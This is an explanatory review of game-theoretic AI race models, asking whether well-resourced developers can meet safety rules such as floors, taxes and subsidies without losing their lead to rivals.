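# Unequal resources in the AI race: whether well-funded developers can follow safety rules and stay ahead

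## Unequal developers, safety rules and the race between them

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and each tries to release the next one before the others do. Economists and AI researchers call this contest a race. The frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable at a given time, differ widely in money, computing power and engineering staff, and many smaller companies follow behind them. Many of these companies also face safety rules. Some rules are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, and others are policies that the companies wrote for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Following them takes money, staff and time that could have gone into a stronger system. A rich developer has more money and staff to spare, which may help it follow the rules and stay ahead, but it has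 no more time than its rivals, and they may not follow the rules at all.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival American firms backed him within weeks, and that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

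Both sides of that dispute can point to effects of inequality. A developer far enough ahead might take more care, since nobody would overtake it during a few extra weeks of testing. A developer far behind might skip those tests because it saw no other way to catch up. A rule that a rich company barely notices could stop a new company from ever starting, making it a barrier to entry whether or not it improved safety. A government that wants safer AI needs to know which of these effects is the largest, because a policy that helps with one can make another worse. For example, funding developers that are behind lowers the barrier to entry but also shrinks the lead that might have let the front-runner be careful.

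### Three questions in one

Whether well-funded developers can follow safety rules and stay ahead depends on whether greater capacity gives a developer a lead, whether a developer can turn capacity into safety, and how its rivals respond.

Capacity is the money, computing power, staff and know-how a developer can put into building AI. A lead is how far the developer in front (the leader) is ahead of another (a laggard), measured in capability or in months. If a laggard needs half a year to build what the leader has today, the lead is six months. Greater capacity should produce a lead, since more computing power allows larger training runs and more experiments, but a laggard may find a more efficient method or copy what the leader has published.

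A lead also falls short of a guarantee. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rival countries, gives the front-runner a probability of winning, when neither side races, of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is the lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. With no lead the odds are even. With a lead equal to σ the front-runner wins about 73% of the time, and the larger the uncertainty, the less a given lead is worth.

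A company can be rich and still not know how to turn its money into safety. Money pays for testers, security staff and computing time for safety experiments, but it may not buy an understanding of AI systems that nobody has yet. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that each buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. One parameter sets how quickly safety improves as spending on it grows. If safety grows with the square root of spending, a developer must spend four times as much to get twice the safety. This calculation leaves out the possibility that more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

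Each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals choose. The standard tool for analysing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. *Nash Equilibrium* (Giocoli, 2017) defines it as a collection of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their systems fully, each wins half the time and can expect 50. If only one skips the tests, it wins 80% of the time, but a tenth of its wins end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so it can expect 72 and its rival 20. If both skip, each wins half the time with the same risk of disaster and can expect 45. Each developer does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so the equilibrium is for both to skip, even though both would do better if both tested.

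*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the model on which much of the later work on AI races builds, suggests how real companies could reach its equilibrium even though they don't calculate it. Each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others, then a little more, until it has no reason to go further.

### Safety taxes, safety floors and disaster risk

The safety tax is what a developer gives up, in performance, money or time, to make a system safe. Jensen and colleagues take the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent system that is not. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, Jan Leike proposes measuring the performance part by how much extra computation the safer model needs to perform as well as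 the other one. If the safer model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that a rule requires, such as a law that forbids companies from releasing a model until outside testers have checked whether it helps people build biological weapons. A floor imposes some safety tax on developers below it, but adds little more than paperwork for those already above it. The same floor can therefore constrain a lagging developer without affecting a cautious leader, or the reverse.

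Disaster risk is the probability that a system built with too little safety causes a catastrophe. In the invented example above, it is one in ten for a winner that skipped its tests. Race models define this risk in different ways. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*; a team that loses the race does no harm, however reckless it was. In the main version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so if the richest one is careful, that removes only one source of danger. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) defines disaster risk as the probability of catastrophe when a developer takes no precautions. Fudenberg and Koh treat it as a hazard that continues for as long as the most capable system is beyond what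 safety research can handle, even if every firm has stopped building.

### Fixed, proportional and delay costs

Governments have detailed manuals for working out what a rule costs. The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates the cost of supplying information to the authorities from the cost of changing what a business does, and divides the latter into labour, overheads, equipment, materials and outside services. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) also distinguishes one-off costs from recurring ones. For a race, how a cost changes with the size of the developer matters more than which of these categories it falls into. On that basis, there are three kinds of cost.

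A fixed cost is the same for every developer, so it takes a larger share of a small budget. The European Commission's expert group report *Models to reduce the disproportionate regulatory burden on SMEs* (2007) gives the example of a form, which takes about as long to fill in whether the figures are large or small. Large firms can also hire specialists to do it, whereas in a small firm the founder often has to. If one developer has a yearly budget of $10 billion and another has $100 million, required tests that cost each of them $10 million take a thousandth of the larger budget and a tenth of the smaller. The large developer had 100 times as much to spend before the tests, and has 111 times as much after paying for them. Leike thought that most of the cost of aligning a language model was fixed, since a model ten times smaller would have needed a similar effort.

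A proportional cost grows with the developer. For example, a safety check that runs on every answer a model gives costs more as the number of customers rises. If the rule takes a tenth of each budget, a developer with 10 billion keeps 9 billion and one with 100 million keeps 90 million. Both have less to spend on capability, but the ratio between their budgets is still 100 to 1.

Some safety rules delay a release, either through a waiting period or through a series of tests that a company has to run one after another. A larger budget does not shorten a fixed waiting period. If a leader that is six months ahead waits three months while its rival keeps building at the leader's former pace, it loses half its lead. If the rival later has to wait three months too, the gap between their release dates returns to six months, provided that the rival learned nothing from the leader in the meantime.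 The effect of a delay on a lead therefore depends a good deal on who else has to wait. Having more staff helps somewhat, because a company can then run some tests at the same time, but Leike lists a chain of training steps (collecting examples, training on them, collecting comparisons between answers, and so on) in which much of the work has to wait for the previous step.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated competing on cost from competing on date. Official cost estimates mostly leave out delay. According to the Commission's toolbox, delays count as "hassle costs", which most assessments do not analyse because the category is poorly defined. This omission may do little harm when the rule applies to an ordinary business, but for a developer whose whole advantage is a few months, the estimate could leave out the rule's largest burden.

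Most real rules combine the three. For example, a required evaluation by outside experts takes staff to prepare documents, more computing power for larger models, and weeks in which the company cannot release anything.

### Whom a rule binds

All of this arithmetic assumed that the rule applied to both developers, but often it does not, sometimes by design. The Commission's expert group describes exemptions as the most common way of easing the burden on small firms, either directly, through a size threshold, or indirectly, through a feature that usually goes with size. The EU AI Act has an indirect exemption. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The threshold applies to models, not companies, but only a developer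 with a great deal of capacity can train a model that large, so the extra duties fall on leaders and many laggards escape them.

Other developers escape a safety rule by evading it or by working in a country that does not have it. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may regulate too little so that their own firms can outcompete foreign ones. If a developer with 10 billion dollars spends a tenth of its budget on compliance, it still has 90 times as much left as a rival with 100 million that spends nothing on it. But it has less left than a rival with 9.5 billion that spends nothing on compliance, and when budgets are this close, the difference can decide the race. Leike makes a similar argument about companies, saying that those in a highly competitive market cannot accept a significant safety burden unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them.

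### Obeying a rule and being safe

A developer complies when it does what a rule demands. For disaster risk, it is safe when its systems do not cause catastrophes. A company may pass every required test and still release a model with a danger that none of the tests covered, while a company exempt from all testing may release a harmless one. The gap between compliance and safety depends on how good the rule is. A rich developer may be especially well placed to exploit that gap, since it can hire people to satisfy the wording of a rule at the lowest price.

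Compliance is hard to observe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who say that nobody can reliably measure compliance with the EU AI Act because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability (how far people can understand why a model gave its answer). The companies' own safety policies raise a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they tend to focus on a subset of the risks and typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

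Many formal models assume that more precaution makes a system safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the number *s* stands for both the precautions a team takes and the probability that its system turns out well, so more precaution means more safety by definition. A result about *s* applies to a real rule only to the extent that the rule requires precautions that work.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

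The oldest evidence comes from formal models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces its approach to economists' models of patent races, from 1979 onwards, in which firms compete to invent something first. Fudenberg and Koh say AI differs from these races because the research itself exposes all the firms to a common disaster. Formal models often lead to unexpected conclusions, but they can show only that those conclusions follow from their assumptions, not that the assumptions are true. For example, Jensen and colleagues object that the earlier AI models they discuss treat a developer's capability as given, when real developers have to buy it. Two models that differ on such a point can lead to opposite advice even if neither contains a mistake.

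Theoretical models of the race assume calculating players, while experiments observe how real ones behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game between two imaginary companies. In each round, a company chooses either safe development, which moves it one step forward at a cost, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps forward and adds to its risk of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the players don't know when it will end. The company in front at the end wins the prize, or shares it if there is a tie. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on language models playing the same game. Because the experimenters set the risks and the prize, they can measure how changing either one affects behaviour.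 It is unclear how closely a person playing for a modest reward resembles a company with investors, lawyers and a board.

Estimates of compliance costs made before a rule takes effect are forecasts, often based on what the affected firms say they expect to pay. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2025), which advises the EU's institutions, criticises European policymaking for relying too heavily on such forecasts. Even a perfect estimate of one company's costs would not show what its rivals did in the meantime.

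Studies of other regulated industries can draw on many firms and decades of data, which AI lacks, so they can show whether large firms gained ground after a rule took effect. But banks and chemical plants do not usually compete for a single prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and if one fails, its competitors do not all fail with it. Each comparison with AI therefore has to be justified.

The AI developers' own record is the most direct evidence on the question, but also the weakest. It covers a few companies over a few years, and much of it is what those companies chose to publish about their own conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own safety policies, partly because most of the policies are recent and there is no standard external audit.

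## Race models in which the size of the lead sets the level of safety

Armstrong and colleagues built a very simple model of how a lead affects safety, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes *c* as how quickly a team could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions, so a developer with more resources should have a higher *c*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, between 0 and 1, and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and only that team can cause a disaster, with probability 1 − *s*.

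The model measures a lead in the same unit as the scores. Going from no precautions to complete ones lowers a team's score by one point. If complete precautions would take a developer six months, a lead of 0.3 is a little under two months.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give two reasons why enmity might be high. The competitors may already be hostile. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. Or the technology may give the winner so much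 power that losing is dangerous.

Enmity measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so a developer that fears disasters more has lower enmity, even if it likes its rivals no better. If a company values winning $10 billion more than a rival's safe win and $100 billion more than a disaster, its enmity is 0.1.

### How much safety a lead pays for

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the nearest laggard by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is just under *s* − Δ, since that is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader only if

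$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

So the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity, 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, and complete safety at an enmity of 0.3. Choosing a lower level would add risk without improving its chance of winning.

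The laggard never builds anything, but the more care it takes, the more the leader can take. In the equilibrium that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive for this case, the laggard's safety level is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, this is 0.3, which gives the laggard exactly the same score as the leader, whose safety level is 0.6. At full enmity, the laggard takes no precautions.

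### A safety floor that only the leader obeys

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no regulator, but the same condition shows what would happen if one were added. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.9, and the leader obeys it while the laggard evades it. The leader can comply and still win only if Δ/*e* is at least 0.9. With a lead of 0.3, that requires an enmity of a third or less. At full enmity, the laggard wins by lowering its safety level to just below 0.6.

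The leader's defeat can make the world safer. Without the rule, the leader would have won with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster. With the rule, the laggard wins with a risk of about 40%, because the rule slows the leader and the laggard can overtake it while still taking some precautions. If the leader is 0.6 ahead, though, the rule raises the risk from 40% to about 70%, because the laggard has to cut its safety to just below 0.3 to win. At full enmity, a floor of 0.9 that only the leader obeys lowers the disaster risk if the lead is under 0.45 and raises it if the lead is between 0.45 and 0.9. If the lead is larger than 0.9, the floor has no effect because the leader was already above it.

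If the floor applies to both developers and both obey it, any lead is enough to stay ahead. The leader can choose 0.9, and the laggard cannot legally go lower. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can take complete precautions, since a laggard at the floor would still have a lower score. So in this model, a well-funded developer can follow strict rules and stay ahead if its lead is large relative to enmity or if its rivals also have to follow the rules.

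*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar situation that arises without any law, when the front-runner in effect imposes a safety floor on itself alone. In the paper's model, each country either pauses (no risk) or races (a 15% risk of catastrophe), rather than choosing from a continuous range of safety levels. When the two countries are nearly equal and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. In a case the paper calls "Subversion", the front-runner is far enough ahead, and worried enough about catastrophe, to pause, while the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking it and races.

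Enmity is easier to change than a lead, at least on paper. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, a proposal from 2020 under which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. A company then has less to lose if a rival wins, since much of the rival's prize would go to good causes. If every company pledges a share τ, enmity falls from *e* to

$$e \cdot \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

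where *d* says how poorly the companies regard the donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (no better than a disaster). Take the leader that was 0.3 ahead at full enmity. If *d* is 0, a pledge of two thirds would let it comply with a floor of 0.9 and win, even against a laggard that evaded the rule. If *d* is 0.4, the pledge has to be about 77%. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and a company that has just won such a race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

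### What developers know about their rivals

The race described so far assumes what Armstrong and colleagues call public information, meaning that every team knows exactly how capable the others are. They compare this with private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and no information, where teams don't know even their own. In 2013 they thought the no-information case was close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed.

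When two teams are at full enmity with μ = 2 and neither knows anything, both take complete precautions and the disaster risk is zero. If one team reduced its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses the safety level

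$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

or complete safety if *x* is larger than the denominator. In the example that is *x*/2, so a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9 and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weakest teams take the most risk. A strong team will probably win anyway, so by cutting corners it would mostly endanger its own victory, whereas a weak team has little to lose. The stronger team still wins every time, which means that the recklessness of weak teams does harm only when all the teams are weak. Averaged over all the possible capabilities, the disaster risk is one third.

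With public information, the risk is five twelfths, or about 42%. Even a very capable leader now takes risks if it knows a rival is close behind. The two teams are less than one point apart in three quarters of races, and in all of those races the leader takes less than full precautions.

The formula that the 2013 report prints for private information is wrong when μ is small. It gives the disaster risk as 1 − μⁿ/((*n* + 1)(*ne* − *e* + 1)), but the integral it comes from works out at

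$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(ne-e+1)}.$$

For two teams at full enmity with μ = 1, the printed formula gives a risk of 83%, while the correct one gives 67%. The formulas agree at μ = 2, so the example above still holds. At μ = 1, private and public information are equally dangerous, but the printed formula gives a higher risk for private information.

With that correction, the model gives these disaster risks for two teams:

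| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls as μ grows, because differences in capability then outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. Risk falls faster with private information, because a disaster then requires every team to be weak, whereas with public information it only requires the top two to be close. But when enmity is moderate and μ is small, public information is safer. So the model doesn't support a general rule that AI developers should hide their progress, and Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

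More competitors usually increase the risk. At full enmity and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 42% to 67%, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer together than two teams on their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers, and the same reasoning counts against funding laggards.

### When the better developer can lose

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added a condition to the abstract: the results would point towards ways of making AI safer if they persisted in more realistic models. One notable unrealistic feature is that the team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead, so a tiny cut in safety can win the entire prize.

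Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this certainty with a probability. If *k* is a developer's score after subtracting its safety level, developer 1 beats developer 2 with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m(k_1-k_2))}$$

This is the same curve as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with *m* in place of 1/σ. The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each developer has an even chance of winning, whatever either does. At *m* = 5, a developer whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 82% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

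Adding luck matters most when two developers are equally capable. In the original model, the leader's safety level is zero when its lead is zero. In the version with luck, two equal developers who know that they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. At full enmity, they choose complete safety if decisiveness is 2 or less, and a safety level of 0.4 if it is 5. A developer has less reason to risk a disaster by taking a shortcut if it can't be sure the shortcut will win it the race.

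Luck also softens what a one-sided rule does to the leader. Applying both models to the leader that was 0.3 ahead at full enmity, with a floor of 0.9, gives the following:

| Who obeys the floor | Higher score always wins: leader's chance of winning | Higher score always wins: disaster risk | *m* = 5: leader's chance of winning | *m* = 5: disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no floor | 100% | 70% | 62% | 55% |
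| Only the leader | 0% | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 79% | 7% |

A leader that complies alone no longer forfeits the race, but the laggard becomes more likely to win. When the rule covers both developers, the leader does better than it would with no rule, because the laggard can't catch up by skimping on safety. A well-funded leader therefore has a selfish reason to support a strict rule, provided that someone enforces it on everyone.

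Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure leads developers to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety if they learn they are close. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. At a decisiveness of 6, a developer whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 86% of the time, so disclosure does harm only once a small advantage wins fairly reliably. Having no information was always at least as safe as private information.

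They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, a rule that requires companies to publish their capabilities could reduce risk for years and then increase it. A regulator would have trouble telling when that change happens, since *m* is hard to measure. They suggest judging it by how confident developers sound about the remaining steps. That seems a weak guide for AI, where companies have commercial reasons to sound confident.

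The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their model but can't test it. In the 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a developer taking risks because it thought it was behind. But they chose the case to illustrate the model, and building many missiles doesn't mean building unsafe ones.

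In a summary for a wider audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict for close rivals. Uncertain progress would explain this, but so would low enmity or a market in which the runner-up can still profit, and the observation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

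### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the original assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In this version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, which fits cases where laggards also run dangerous tests or release dangerous systems. Disaster risk rises with the loser's weight. Each developer gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but bears the full burden of taking them, so it takes fewer. Very weak developers may become more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but this does not offset the overall increase in risk.

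Because the capable developers have become more tempted to neglect safety, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers focus more on them, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

A longer lead does not make the race safer in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model of a race over time by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap never raises the risk, however hostile the teams are.

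### What these models assume about money

In all the versions based on *c* − *s*, every developer gives up the same number of points for a given level of safety. A team with a capability of 2 and a team with a capability of 0.5 both give up 0.9 points to reach a safety level of 0.9. Greater capability helps a developer only by putting it further ahead. The developer can't hire more testers to finish its safety work sooner, or get more safety for the same loss of speed. The models therefore can't be used to test whether more money makes safety easier to achieve, because they assume that it doesn't.

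Developers in these models also cannot raise more money during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption for countries, arguing that such races are usually too short for a government to increase its military budget much. The argument is weaker for companies, which can go back to their investors. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat the effects of safety research as known, and that a cautious developer would spend less on research if it doubted the results.

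*International Races for Risky Technologies (2022)* also makes the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance a variable. One can do the same in the simple model. If complete precautions lower performance by *t* points instead of one, the leader can hold a safety level of Δ/(*te*), so halving *t* for everyone raises safety as much as doubling the lead. For example, at full enmity, a leader who is two months ahead can take a third of the precautions if the full set would take six months. If better tools cut the six months to three, the leader can take two thirds of them with the same lead. Determining whether a rich developer can bring about that reduction by spending more requires models in which developers buy safety.

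## Race models in which developers buy safety with their resources

Jensen and colleagues' model lets developers buy safety with computing power (compute), unlike the models based on *c* − *s*. It can therefore show whether a developer with more compute ends up safer, and what happens when a government or a cloud company sells compute to one developer at a discount.

### How compute becomes performance and safety

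A developer that spends *X*ₚ units of compute on performance reaches a performance of

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

*B* is the developer's skill. A developer with twice the *B* gets twice the performance from the same compute. The exponent β determines how quickly performance grows as the developer adds compute. At β = 0.5, performance is proportional to the square root of compute.

If the developer also spends *X*ₛ units on safety, it gets

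$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

In this model, *s* is the odds that the developer's system does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and α affect safety in the same way that *B* and β affect performance. The last term makes safety depend on the system's performance. Each doubling of performance divides the odds of safety by 2^θ, so at θ = 1 it halves them. At θ = 0 a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and when θ is negative it is easier. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example of a low or negative θ, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

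The performance equation has reasonable support, because neural networks in many experiments improved along a curve of this shape as researchers added compute. The safety equation has much less support. Jensen and colleagues cite two studies in which language models' scores on some safety benchmarks followed a similar curve, but a benchmark score is very different from the probability of avoiding a catastrophe.

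A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. If one developer has a performance of 3 and its only rival has 1, it wins 75% of the time. If both double their performance, the chances stay the same. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If there is a disaster, each gets −*d*. Each developer also pays for its compute. In the terms of the earlier models, enmity is 1/(1 + *d*).

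Developers in this model buy as much compute as they find worthwhile, with no fixed budget. A developer counts as well-resourced if it pays less for each unit of compute or gets more performance out of it.

### What a larger budget does to safety

Suppose a developer multiplies its spending on both performance and safety by *c*. Its odds of safety are then multiplied by

$$c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

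The α term is the gain from spending more on safety, and the θβ term is the loss from having a more capable system to make safe. Suppose α = β = 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If it spends ten times as much overall and the same share on safety, then at θ = 0.5 its odds rise by a factor of about 1.8, which brings its chance to 88%. At θ = 1 nothing changes. At θ = 1.5 its odds are multiplied by about 0.56, and its chance drops to 69%. So greater resources can make a developer more dangerous even if it spends the same share of them on safety.

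A safety floor can change how developers divide their resources between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues don't include one, but we can use their equations to work out what a developer would give up to meet it. The table compares two equally skilled developers, one with 100 units of compute and one with 10. The floor is the odds of safety that the smaller developer can reach by devoting a fifth of its compute to safety. The last column assumes that the smaller developer ignores the floor and puts everything into performance.

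| θ | Share of compute the larger developer must spend on safety | Its chance of winning if both obey | Its chance of winning if only it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 77% | 75% |
| 1 | 20% | 76% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% | 71% |

If neither developer spent anything on safety, the larger one would win 76% of the time. A developer with ten times its rival's compute therefore loses little of its advantage by obeying the floor, even when the rival cheats and θ is high. But at θ = 1, a developer that obeys the floor while its rival cheats remains the favourite only if it has more than 1.25 times as much compute.

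The value of θ also determines how the share of compute needed to meet the floor varies with a developer's size. At θ = 1 the requirement is proportional, and every developer gives up a fifth of its compute. At θ = 0.5 the small developer gives up a larger share, much as it would with a fixed cost. At θ = 1.5 the larger developer gives up a larger share, because it is building a more capable system and has to make that system just as safe.

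The race is dangerous even if the larger developer stays ahead. In these equations, a developer that spends nothing on safety has zero odds of being safe, so its system is certain to cause a disaster. If only the winner's system can do harm, the risk of disaster at θ = 1 is at least 26%, the cheating rival's chance of winning. If losers' systems can cause disasters too, a disaster is certain, however careful the larger developer is.

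Jensen and colleagues apply the scaling result to a race between two identical developers who respond to each other. Raising the price of compute for both makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this inequality, but the derivation gives the version stated here.) If α = β, a tax on compute would therefore reduce the risk of disaster when θ is above 1 and increase it when θ is below 1.

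Nobody has measured θ for the kind of disaster the race model describes. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. This is weak evidence about θ, since a language model that refuses rude requests may still be dangerous in ways that harmlessness tests don't cover.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can bring the disaster risk arbitrarily close to zero, as long as a disaster harms the developers at all (*d* > 0).

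This happens because a developer far ahead gains little from getting further ahead. When the race is even, improving performance by 1% adds about 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. For a developer that already wins 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.09 points, and at 99% it adds only 0.01. The leader also has more to lose from a disaster, because it would probably have won the prize otherwise. It therefore spends its cheap compute on safety. Its rivals have almost no chance of winning, so they stop spending much on performance. When θ is above zero, their weak systems are easy to make safe, and they have a reason to do so because a disaster would hurt them too.

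A smaller subsidy can raise the risk if it lets one developer buy somewhat more compute but leaves its rival close enough to compete. The subsidised developer still wants more performance, and if θ is high enough, the danger from its system grows faster than its extra safety spending can offset. In the simulations that Jensen and colleagues show, unless θ is low, safety first falls as one developer's price drops and rises only once the price is very low. They don't estimate how large a subsidy, in dollars, would be enough to improve safety.

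The result also assumes a fixed prize. A developer that values better performance apart from winning, for example because it wants powerful AI sooner, may keep spending on performance after it has secured the race. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is then not strictly true. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI companies, which earn more from a better product whether or not a rival is close behind.

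Jensen and colleagues simulate a race in which one developer has twice the skill (*B*) of the other and a moderate subsidy halves the price of compute for whoever receives it. When θ is high, subsidising the stronger developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one. Both are reluctant to spend on safety, because safety is expensive for a capable system, and widening the gap between them eases some of the competitive pressure on the stronger developer. Helping the weaker one would narrow the gap and make both cut corners on safety. At the highest values of θ in the simulation, however, the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

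When θ is low, which developer it is safer to help depends on whether losers can cause disasters. If they can, helping the weaker developer is safer. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and subsidizing the stronger one would mainly push its rival to spend less on safety to keep up. If only the winner's system can do harm, the rival's recklessness matters less because it rarely wins, and helping the stronger developer is safer whenever θ is above −1. At θ = −1, doubling a system's performance would by itself double its odds of safety.

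A government can reduce risk by helping whichever developer takes safety most seriously, but this works less often than one would expect. In one set of simulations, two developers are equally good at safety, but one overestimates its ability and so spends too little on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the overconfident developer overestimates itself by a lot, subsidising its rival is always safer. If it overestimates itself only slightly, subsidising the overconfident developer can be safer. If losers can cause disasters too, subsidising the rival is not always safer, even when the overestimate is large.

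Jensen and colleagues also let the developers differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. Under many parameter values, it was safer to subsidise the developer that feared disasters *less*. A developer that fears disasters won't give up much safety even when it is losing, whereas its more reckless rival will. Putting the reckless one in front removes its reason to give up safety. Anyone who argues that a careful company should stay at the frontier so that careless ones don't win therefore has to consider what the careless ones will do once they are behind.

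Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically rather than proving them, because the equations have no neat solution. They had a computer adjust each developer's spending in response to the other's until neither wanted to change. They repeated this for a finite set of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them, so a claim could still fail at values they didn't try. They also assume that no developer can enter or leave the race, which matters most for the very large subsidy, since real rivals might quit.

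Compute is also the only input. A real developer needs safety researchers as well, and it can't hire ten times as many of them as quickly as it can rent ten times as many chips. It also uses much of its compute to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes compute for safety from its customers, it still reaches each new capability on the same date. In Gan's baseline, moving compute this way, mostly early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. A developer with many customers may therefore be able to spend more compute on safety without slowing down. But Gan models a single lab under a regulator, so no rival can win over the customers it neglects.

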